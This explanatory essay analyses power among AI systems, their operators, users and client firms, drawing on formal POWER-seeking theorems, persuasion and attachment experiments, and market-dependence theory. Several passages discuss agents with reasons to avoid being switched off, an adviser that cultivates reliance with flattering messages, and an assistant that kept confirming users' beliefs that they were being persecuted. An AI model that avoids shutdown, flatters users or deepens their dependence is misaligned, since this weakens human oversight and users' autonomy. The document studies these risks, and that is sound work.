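Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on which goals we average over. If the only goal we consider is being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER. They address this by comparing states under every possible reshuffling of the rewards.

Suppose a door on the left leads to one outcome and a door on the right leads to two. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which is which. There are six ways to assign the values, and in four of them the best outcome is behind the right door. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this: if one state offers a copy of everything another offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many ways of assigning the values give it the higher POWER as give it the lower. Being switched off is a state that leads nowhere else, so they conclude that most goals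 give an agent a reason to avoid it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting the ways an agent's goals could be rearranged reveals little about its behaviour, because the agent acts on the goals it has. The count would matter if small changes in training could easily have given the agent any of the rearranged goals, but that claim needs a separate argument.

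He illustrates the problem with an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland replaces the switched-off state and is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reshufflings favour going there. If we accept this result, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. The more natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

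Dreamland also makes power harder to measure. Suppose a shop sells one model of dishwasher in ten barely different shades of white. A customer has POWER of 0.91 and 3.3 bits of empowerment if the shades count separately, but only 0.50 and 0 bits if they count as one. Someone has to decide which differences matter before calculating either measure, and that decision depends on what people care about. Heitzig and Potham face a similar decision when they choose the set of possible goals.

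Thorstad's other main objection is that gaining POWER need not harm anyone. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or drink green tea. Even if power would help an agent achieve some of its goals, its other goals may restrain it. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

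Turner and colleagues had already conceded some of this in the original paper. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and they only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. They also recognized that designers try to choose good goals, which makes some reshufflings less likely than others, but thought it might still be hard to find goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

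*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents maximize a sum of rewards over time and considers any ranking of final outcomes, but still assumes that agents maximize expected utility. Using several definitions of power, he shows that power is useful for most randomly chosen goals, to a degree that depends on the definition. But he proves that no definition of this kind can rank every pair of options. In many situations, we can't say which choice would give an agent more power unless we know something about what it wants.

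In the table of measures, for example, someone who can choose between two outcomes with a one-in-ten risk of error has slightly more POWER than someone who can choose between two coin tosses, but only about half as much empowerment. Because both formulas always produce a number, it is easy to overlook that the ranking may come from the formula rather than the situation.

Tarsney thinks power is more useful for predicting an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be at least as well placed as any other, whatever it wanted. To predict an agent's choices between more ordinary options, such as more money or more free time, we would need to know its goals.

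### An adviser and the person it advises

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids averaging over goals and includes the relation between two parties from the start. He ranks one position above another only if it allows every future that the other allows, which makes it at least as good for every possible goal. A rich person who can't leave the house and a poor person who can travel anywhere remain unranked. Oberman also objects that POWER doesn't separate control from luck. In the table, someone who gets the same outcome whatever she does has POWER of 0.50, although she controls nothing. However, his approach can't be used to show that most goals would lead an agent to seek power.

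Oberman models a person and an AI adviser that can act only by sending messages. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε, called her *reliance*, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Oberman defines power differently for the person and the adviser.

The person's power is the value she can guarantee. For a given goal *u*, it is

*W*<sub>*u*</sub> = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>σ</sub> *V*<sub>*u*</sub>,

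where *V*<sub>*u*</sub> is the total value she gets, π is her plan and σ is the adviser's choice of messages. In words, she picks the best plan she can, on the assumption that the adviser will send whatever messages are worst for her. The result doesn't depend on whether the adviser would really do this, a feature that Oberman takes from Pettit's account of freedom.

Oberman measures the adviser's power by the largest difference it could make to the probability of any event, compared with the person's default, meaning what would have happened without the adviser. He describes Dahl's definition of power as the same idea in prose. In the dishwasher example, the adviser's power would be at least the 0.15 that Dahl's formula gives, and perhaps more, because another message might have a larger effect. Oberman's quantity includes the capacity to cause havoc that benefits nobody, which is left out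 when influence is defined as the ability to get what one intends.

The person's guarantee corresponds to outcome control, and the adviser's deviation corresponds to influence. Both depend on ε. If someone follows advice 30 per cent of the time, the adviser can change the probability of any event in that round by at most 0.3. These effects can accumulate because each round starts from where the previous one ended.

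#### How reliance grows

Oberman lets the adviser's messages change how much the person relies on it. He imagines someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route herself.

Two things happen to reliance between one round and the next. A fraction δ of it fades. The rest of her behaviour, 1 − ε, is still independent, and the adviser converts a fraction η of that into new reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, which Oberman calls the intensity of cultivation. Together these give

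ε<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − δ)ε<sub>*t*</sub> + η(1 − ε<sub>*t*</sub>).

If the adviser cultivates reliance at the same rate in every round, growth and decay balance when δε = η(1 − ε), that is, when ε = η/(η + δ). In each round the distance from this level shrinks by the same factor, 1 − δ − η. If reliance starts at zero, then after *t* rounds it is

ε<sub>*t*</sub> = [η/(η + δ)] × [1 − (1 − δ − η)<sup>*t*</sup>].

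Without decay, this becomes 1 − (1 − η)<sup>*t*</sup>, which approaches complete reliance however slowly the adviser cultivates it. If reliance decays as fast as the adviser cultivates it, it never exceeds one half.

#### How much the person can lose

Let *V*<sub>alone</sub> be the most the person could get with no adviser, with each round worth between 0 and 1. Oberman proves that

0 ≤ *V*<sub>alone</sub> − *W* ≤ ε/(1 − γ)².

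To derive the upper limit, suppose she sticks to the plan that would be best if she were alone. In any round, the advice diverts her from it with probability at most ε. The rewards from that round onwards are worth at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), so she can't lose more than this from one diversion. Her expected loss from each round is therefore at most ε/(1 − γ). Adding up all the rounds, with later ones discounted, multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ).

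If γ is 0.9, the most she could get is 10. With reliance of 0.05, she could then lose up to 5, half of that maximum. But the limit is loose, and once ε reaches 1 − γ, here 0.1, it no longer excludes any possible loss.

Oberman's simplest example has a single choice that repeats. Suppose a student can work through a problem himself, which is worth 1 to him, or copy an answer, which is worth 0. Without advice, he always does the work. The worst an adviser can do is tell him to copy every time. He then copies with probability ε and works otherwise, so his guaranteed value per round is 1 − ε.

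The table follows the student for 200 rounds with a cultivation rate of 0.01, starting from no reliance.

| Rounds | Reliance without decay | Guaranteed value | Reliance with decay of 0.01 | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

After 50 rounds without decay, the student can guarantee only about 0.61 per round, although no single message raised his reliance by more than 0.01. If γ is 0.9, he loses a total of about 4 out of a possible 10. The general limit on the loss is much higher, about 40, because it allows for diversions that ruin the whole future, whereas the student who copies today can still do the work tomorrow.

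Suppose the adviser always tells him to do the work. He gets 1 in every round, but after 50 rounds of growing reliance his guarantee is still 0.61, and he would do much worse if the adviser changed.

Oberman therefore separates several parts of a person's loss. Past advice may have left her in worse circumstances, and her reliance may have lowered what she can guarantee from there. He adds these losses together and subtracts an amount if the adviser treats her better than the worst case. For example, a shop that closed its call centre on a consultant's advice would still lack one after it stopped relying on him.

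#### What the model assumes

Oberman shows that, for any goal, relying more on an adviser never increases what a person can guarantee. His proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Without this assumption, more reliance could even reduce what the adviser can achieve. For example, an adviser that wanted the student to do the work, but could only tell him to copy, would achieve less as the student became more obedient. The assumption seems reasonable for a language model, which can recommend almost anything.

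The model also assumes that the person makes no use of advice she doesn't follow. A real driver might hear "turn left here", guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Someone who can learn from advice like this can guarantee at least as much as the person in the model, and possibly more. Oberman has not established whether such a person's guarantee would fall steadily as her reliance grew.

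The model also uses a single number for reliance, whatever the advice, so the student is as likely to follow a terrible suggestion as a sensible one. Most people would trust an assistant about directions long before they trusted it about selling their house, and would notice some bad advice, so the figure of 0.61 could be too pessimistic. On the other hand, Oberman holds constant what people can do without help, which leaves out the loss to a driver who has forgotten the way home and would be worse off even if she stopped relying on the assistant. He calls the reliance equation a caricature, and the rate of 0.01 is an illustration, not an estimate from real users.

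Finally, Oberman's model holds the person's preferences fixed. It measures each loss by what the person wanted at the start, and Oberman leaves to future work the question of advice that changes what people want. The model therefore doesn't settle the case of the user who stopped caring about her privacy.

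## How much power do AI systems and their operators have over users?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots every week. In modeling reliance, Oberman had to assume how readily such people follow advice, but experiments can measure some of this directly. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether chatbots influence people by changing their opinions. Others have studied whether people become attached to chatbots or lose skills by using them. These findings are relevant to how dependent users become, and therefore to how much control an operator has over outcomes they value.

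### Experiments on persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the difference between the groups measures influence much as Dahl's formula does, but on opinions instead of actions.

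Conversations with a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by an average of 11.8 points, so agreement that would otherwise have averaged 50 would average about 62 afterwards. This figure is not the percentage of people who changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 32 still disagrees.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told simply to be persuasive had an average effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people fear more, added less than one point. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.

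Researchers compared two versions of GPT-4o that they thought were the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive because OpenAI had trained it differently in the later stages, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. An operator can therefore change how strongly a product affects its users' opinions without changing the product's name.

Smaller operators can also build persuasive AI systems. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of an older version of GPT-4o.

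*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public, 6.9 for professional fundraisers, and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

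The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This raised the debaters' effect to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's in that experiment. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims each, down from 37 when it could write freely. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

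In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21p. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years raised it by 7p. The sums are tiny, but the AI influenced people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions.

Effects on voting preferences seem to be smaller. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* summarizes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, told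 Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge effect". Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland found larger effects.

### From the laboratory to an election

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third remained in the American election experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up found no lasting effect on donations. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not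 these follow-ups, so the follow-up results are more tentative.

As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign persuades one adult in twenty to have a conversation like those in the 2026 study. An effect of 12.9 points on each of them would move average national opinion by about 0.65 points, of which about 0.1 points would remain ten months later. That could still matter in a very close contest if rival campaigns didn't cancel it out.

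Even this may be too high. Participants were paid to take the surveys, and their typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes. Few voters might give a campaign's chatbot that much time. People in the American election experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its effect in a real campaign is uncertain (Nature Asia, 2025). But many people use the same assistant every day. If repeated conversations renew the effect or add to it, measuring one conversation could understate the effect of a year of them. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions that still need research.

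In these experiments, the models argued for positions that the researchers had chosen, so the results show how much influence someone can have by instructing a model to persuade. They don't show how often operators give such instructions, or how much a model changes people's views in an ordinary conversation about politics when nobody has told it to persuade them.

A model's supplier also has some control, even when others write the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a supplier could favor one of two campaigns with equal access to its models by deciding which positions the models will argue for. If a model argued for lower taxes but refused to argue for higher ones, the supplier would control something that both campaigns valued. It would also affect what voters read without writing any of either campaign's material.

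### Attachment and reliance

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, based on how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how much separation from it distressed them.

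Most participants were not very dependent, and their average score after the first week was 1.45. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study more dependent, lonelier and less sociable than others, after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of time, so people who were becoming attached may have used the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people dependent.

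Distress at separation is part of the harm an operator would cause by cutting users off, so the trial provides some evidence about outcome control. But it doesn't measure outside options, so someone who would be miserable for an evening and then happily move to a rival chatbot might get the same score as someone who would never find a substitute.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to showing that an operator's design choices can create attachment. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. Its manner ranged from formal and distant to joking, claiming to have feelings and talking about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which they talked to for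 five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People who used the friendlier versions scored 6.0 points higher out of 100 on sadness when conversations ended than people who used the distant versions, and 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. People at first rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

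This result fits Thibaut and Kelley's distinction between satisfaction and dependence. A user can enjoy a chatbot less each week and still find it harder to give up. If an operator chose a friendly personality to produce this attachment, it would have used influence to increase its outcome control, as in the earlier example of the imaginary companion app.

For every 23 people who used a friendly version of the AI instead of a distant one, about one additional person grew sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less. The friendliest version produced less attachment than a moderately friendly one, so operators can't keep increasing dependence just by adding warmth.

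### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025, rather than running an experiment on volunteers. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used other AI models to classify the conversations so that they did not have to read users' messages themselves.

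They count people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This differs from losing the power to secure valued outcomes. A rich person who controls a great deal could be situationally disempowered, and a well-informed prisoner might not be.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values. They found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the assistant repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that spies or relatives were persecuting them. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations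 about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

Some users acted on false beliefs or regretted what they had done. Signs of actual distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actual distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. In one pattern, people sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted and later said the words didn't feel like their own. These rates are probably too low, since most people who regret following advice have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have a severe potential for distorted beliefs.

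These figures do not measure outcome control, and they don't quite measure influence either, because they don't include a comparison with what users would have believed or done without the assistant. The most common mechanism of distorted beliefs was the assistant agreeing with something the user already thought, so some users would probably have kept the belief anyway. There is also no sign that anyone at Anthropic wanted users to believe they were being followed.

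However, an operator's intentions can become less clear over time. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. An operator that trained its models on such ratings could make them more likely to flatter users by confirming their views, without meaning to mislead anyone. If the operator knew about this effect and kept using the ratings the same way, the result would be harder to call an accident.

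The study does contain some evidence of dependence. In the most severe cases, users asked the assistant what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Some worried about running out of messages. The operator controls how many messages they can send, so these users had reason to care about its decisions even if all the advice they received was good.

### Losing skills

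People who can no longer do a task without AI have a worse alternative to using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared different patients from different months, so something other than lost skill may have contributed to the fall.

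People may also fail to acquire a skill when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, while the others averaged 67 per cent. The experiment covered a single task, so it does not show how AI affects learning over a career.

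Neither study measures influence or outcome control directly. Their results matter for outcome control because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI has more to lose if it becomes unavailable. She therefore depends on having some suitable system, but this gives a particular supplier power over her only if she would struggle to get a similar system elsewhere.

Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill need not be disempowering. In their example, someone who gives up navigating by the stars in favour of GPS can still perceive the world accurately and act on their values. If power is control over valued outcomes, however, it also matters that a sailor who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars depends more than before on whoever runs the satellites. She may reach every port she wants to, but the operator could take that ability away. This is consistent with Sharma and colleagues'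 description, which concerns how well she acts now.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

An operator can affect users without its model persuading them of anything. The operator sets the price and usage limits, decides how the model behaves, and can withdraw it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a popular model, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users complained. Some had built their working routines around the older model, and others had come to think of it as a friend.

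The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again and that the company would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. The model was back in their menus within a week.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI retired the model as planned.

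OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT is a clear case of outcome control, because OpenAI alone decided whether ChatGPT would offer the model. Developers could still pay for access to it, however, so a determined user could reach it through another company's app. Others could use GPT-5 or a rival chatbot. Each user lost the difference in value between GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the best of these alternatives. That loss was probably small for someone who wanted recipes and large for someone who had confided in GPT-4o every night.

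The figure of 0.1 per cent measures how many people chose GPT-4o, not how much they cared about it. On a service with more than 800 million weekly users, it could represent hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI's earlier decisions had also helped lower the figure, since free users could no longer choose the model and paying users got a newer one by default.

OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o in August shows how an operator can use its control over access. People who had used the model for free now had a reason to subscribe. If OpenAI restored it partly to sell subscriptions, it was converting outcome control into influence, as Thibaut and Kelley described. If it only wanted to placate its existing customers, the decision could still have changed what other users did, but OpenAI would not have intended that effect.

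### Memory as a cost of leaving

Many assistants now store information from earlier conversations. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this gives operators power because the assistant can keep and search the whole history of the relationship, while the user forgets most of it. They draw on Emerson's theory, among others, and list growing dependence as one way memory turns into power.

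A woman is choosing between two equally good assistants, neither of which knows anything about her. Each is worth 5 to her, on the scale used for the shop, so she doesn't depend on either. She picks one and tells it about her health, work and family for two years. It is now worth 8 to her because she no longer has to explain herself. The other assistant still knows nothing about her and is still worth 5, so her dependence on the first has risen from 0 to 3.

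The first operator could now raise its price or show her advertisements, up to a point, without losing her, even if it had not planned this when it added the memory. Most of her dependence would disappear if she could move her records to the other assistant in a usable form. Dorri and Zwick recommend giving users equal access to records and designing systems to forget some things by default.

A company's record of users' conversations with its AI can also give it power over users who don't plan to leave. Dorri and Zwick imagine a customer who disputes a company's decision, such as refusing her a loan. The company quotes from her old conversations with its AI, but she has no comparable record, so she can't easily show that the company has left something out.

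Dorri and Zwick offer these ideas as propositions for other researchers to test and report no data of their own. The trial by Kirk and colleagues partly tests them, because some versions of its model could draw on each user's previous chats. Users noticed the difference, rating those versions' memory of them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for versions without access to earlier chats. But memory had little or no effect on most outcomes. Personal information also added very little to persuasion in the 2025 experiments.

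These results count against the idea that memory makes an assistant irresistible. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to leave, because participants had only four weeks to build up a history and were not asked to move to a rival. A better test would offer long-term users money to change assistants, let only some of them take their records, and compare how much each group demanded.

### What users hold over operators

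A single user has almost no power over a large operator, but users acting together may have much more. Suppose ten million people each pay $20 a month for an assistant. If one of them leaves, the operator loses a ten-millionth of its subscription income, while the user may lose two years of records or something she regards as a companion. If they all left, the operator would lose $200 million a month.

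Users need to act together to use this power, which Emerson's theory treats as forming a coalition. The protest of August 2025 worked a little like a coalition, although nobody had organized it in advance, and it got results within a day. But OpenAI could satisfy the subscribers without restoring the model for everyone else. By the following February, far fewer people were using the model, so OpenAI had less to lose by disappointing those who remained, even though they may have cared more than anyone.

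Users' attachment to a model gives its operator power over them, but the operator loses much of that power if it withdraws the model. While GPT-4o was available, the users most attached to it had the strongest reason to defend it but the least credible threat to leave, because leaving ChatGPT meant giving the model up or finding another way to reach it. Once OpenAI had withdrawn the model, they no longer had that reason to stay and could cancel their subscriptions with little further loss.

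Users give operators ratings as well as money, and operators use the ratings to train models, so millions of people together help determine how the next model will behave. Few of them intend this when they rate an answer, so it is hardly influence in the full sense. The ratings may also lead operators away from what users would want on reflection, as the favourable ratings in the Claude study suggest.

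Leaving is a clearer signal to an operator than a rating, but the threat of leaving works only if enough users can leave without losing too much. Letting users take their records to a rival would reduce what each of them loses. It would also make a mass departure more plausible, which might lead an operator to treat even its most attached users with more care.

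## How much power do AI companies have over other firms?

A firm that builds its business on a rented AI model usually has more to lose than someone who chats with one at home. It can also do more to protect itself, by negotiating a contract, testing several models or going to court. Management scholars have studied dependence between firms since the 1970s, often using *resource dependence theory*, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). The theory takes Emerson's idea that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A and applies it to organizations.

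### Resource dependence

A firm needs materials, money, staff and customers, and other organizations control many of these. Pfeffer and Salancik hold that a firm depends more on a supplier when the resource it supplies is important to the firm and few others control that resource.

They judge importance by magnitude and criticality. *Magnitude* is the share of a firm's total inputs or outputs that the exchange accounts for. *Criticality* depends on whether the firm could keep working without the resource. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but most offices can't function without it. The online shop might likewise spend 2 per cent of its revenue on its language model but be unable to answer customers if it lost access. Spending alone would therefore understate how much some firms depend on AI.

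An organization can control a resource without owning it. A secretary may decide who sees the boss, and a regulator can make rules about who uses a resource and how. Like the secretary, a cloud company that sells access to someone else's model may decide who gets to use it.

Pfeffer and Salancik also listed ten conditions under which a firm will comply with an outside demand. Several describe dependence: the firm gets something critical from whoever makes the demand, can't get it elsewhere, and controls nothing equally critical in return. But the firm must also know about the demand and be able to meet it, and others must be able to see whether it has complied. The demand must not conflict with those of other organizations the firm relies on. Suppose the provider asks for the shop's customer records, and the shop's bank threatens to close its account if it shares them. The provider can still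 harm the shop as much as before, but the shop may refuse. If it does, the provider has outcome control over the shop without influence over this decision.

Scholars disagree about how well the theory has held up. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint, absorption*, complained that the book was widely cited but used more as an appealing metaphor than as a theory to test. They attributed this partly to ambiguities in the theory. Nienhüser later, however, judged it empirically well confirmed in *Resource Dependence Theory*. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, also found it influential and well supported in several fields, although most researchers had neglected what is arguably its most distinctive part.

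### Mutual dependence and power imbalance

Casciaro and Piskorski's version separates *mutual dependence*, the sum or average of two firms' dependence on each other, from *power imbalance*, the difference in their power. These resemble Emerson's cohesion and power advantage. Wu et al. adopt both concepts but describe imbalance as a ratio.

The ratio of two firms' dependences can give a different impression from the difference between them. Dependences of 3 and 1, as between the shop and its provider, differ by 2, and so do dependences of 10 and 8. But the ratios are 3 and 1.25, so the second pair is much more evenly matched. A ratio can also mislead, since dependences of 0.3 and 0.1 also have a ratio of 3, although neither firm could do the other much harm.

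Firms can escape dependence on a supplier or customer by merging with it. Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers and acquisitions between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers, while power imbalance was an obstacle. A plausible reason is that both firms normally have to agree, and while the weaker firm wants to end its dependence, the stronger one benefits from the existing relationship. If AI follows the same pattern, mergers will mostly join companies that need each other, and a firm that depends heavily on an AI provider that doesn't need it will have to reduce its dependence some other way.

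A firm may also lose by having too much power over a partner it needs. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that unequal power raises concerns about fairness, which make the two sides trade less often and gain less in total. They say this damage grows as the two sides depend more on each other. In an invented example, two evenly matched firms gain 10 from their dealings and take 5 each. If one becomes strong enough to take 70 per cent, but the total gain falls to 6, it gets only 4.2. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported Piskorski and Casciaro's prediction. A model provider that relied on a few large customers might therefore do better with less power over them.

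### Four equal providers

Competition authorities often begin with market shares. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman Index* (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, measured in percentages. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four providers with a quarter of the market each score

25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500.

The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If two of the four providers merged, the index would rise to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750.

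The index does not take account of how long customers need to change providers. Imagine two markets, each with four equal providers whose models are equally good. Customers in the first market can switch in a week, while customers in the second need a year. Having a working model is worth $10,000 a week to each customer. If the provider withdraws, the customer loses

*L* = *v* × max(0, *s* − *n*) + *c*,

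where *v* is the weekly value of the service, *s* is the number of weeks needed to switch, *n* is the number of weeks' notice, and *c* is the cost of the work. The table leaves out *c* and assumes that the customer starts to move as soon as it gets notice.

| | Switching takes a week | Switching takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| HHI | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Loss with no notice | $10,000 | $520,000 |
| Loss with 4 weeks' notice | $0 | $480,000 |
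| Loss with 11 weeks' notice | $0 | $410,000 |

Dependence can even be greater in the less concentrated market. Twenty equal providers give an HHI of only 500, but if switching takes a year, a customer whose provider withdraws without notice still loses $520,000. The customer could choose from all twenty before it signed a contract, but the other nineteen are of little use to it in the first month after a withdrawal.

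Market shares still matter for other reasons. Four companies can coordinate their prices more easily than twenty, and a customer that has a year to switch still needs another provider to switch to. If the shop's provider bought the one rival with compatible software, the shop's dependence could rise sharply even if the HHI rose only slightly.

### What it takes to change models

*Switching costs* are what a customer spends or loses in moving from one supplier to another. For a firm that uses AI, they include rewriting instructions, reconnecting other software, and checking that the new model doesn't make mistakes the old one avoided.

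OpenAI's retirement of older models gives some idea of the work that switching can involve. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would end developers' access to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models on 11 December. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), most programs need only a new model name, but others need more work because the replacements accept different settings. One replacement can use outside tools only through OpenAI's Responses API, a set of commands for sending requests to its models. A firm that rewrites its software to use these commands will have to rewrite it again to move to a rival that doesn't support them.

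Some customers have also *fine-tuned* a model, meaning they trained it further on their own examples. TecAdmin reports that these versions stop working on the same day as the model they came from. Customers may still have their examples, but they must train and test a replacement.

The change can also affect what customers pay. Suppose a firm uses GPT-5 mini to sort documents. Each month the model reads a billion tokens, which are fragments of words, and writes 100 million. At the prices TecAdmin lists, this costs $450. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $1,500, while a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $150. The firm saves money if Luna does the job well enough. Otherwise, unless a rival offers something better, the firm pays another $1,050 a month because of a decision it had no part in.

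This evidence suggests that switching models can be easy for a simple program and expensive for one that a firm has customized heavily. It probably understates the cost of switching to another AI company, since all these moves are from one OpenAI model to another.

*Vertical integration*, in which one company operates at several stages of production, can make a provider less dependent on its customers. In the earlier example, the provider earned 5 from the shop and could earn 4 elsewhere. Suppose the provider opens its own appliance shop, which would pick up business worth 2 if the first shop lost the provider's service. The provider would then earn 6 by withdrawing, 1 more than by continuing to serve the first shop. The first shop depends on the provider as much as before, but the provider no longer has a financial reason to keep serving it. Some AI companies are in a similar position. OpenAI,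 for example, supplies models to makers of coding tools and has its own coding tool, Codex.

A customer can also use vertical integration to defend itself. If the shop owned a model, no provider could withdraw it, but the shop would need the money and skills to keep it up to date.

### Open-weight models as an outside option

A cheaper defence is an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the numbers that training produced so that others can download and run it. The developer can stop releasing new versions, but it can't recall copies that firms already have. Suppose the shop gets 8 from its provider and would get 7 from an open-weight model. Its dependence on the provider is then only 1, even if it never uses the open model. The shop would need its own computers or a cloud company to run the open model, so it might come to depend on the cloud company instead. But several cloud companies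 can run the same open model, which makes each of them easier to replace.

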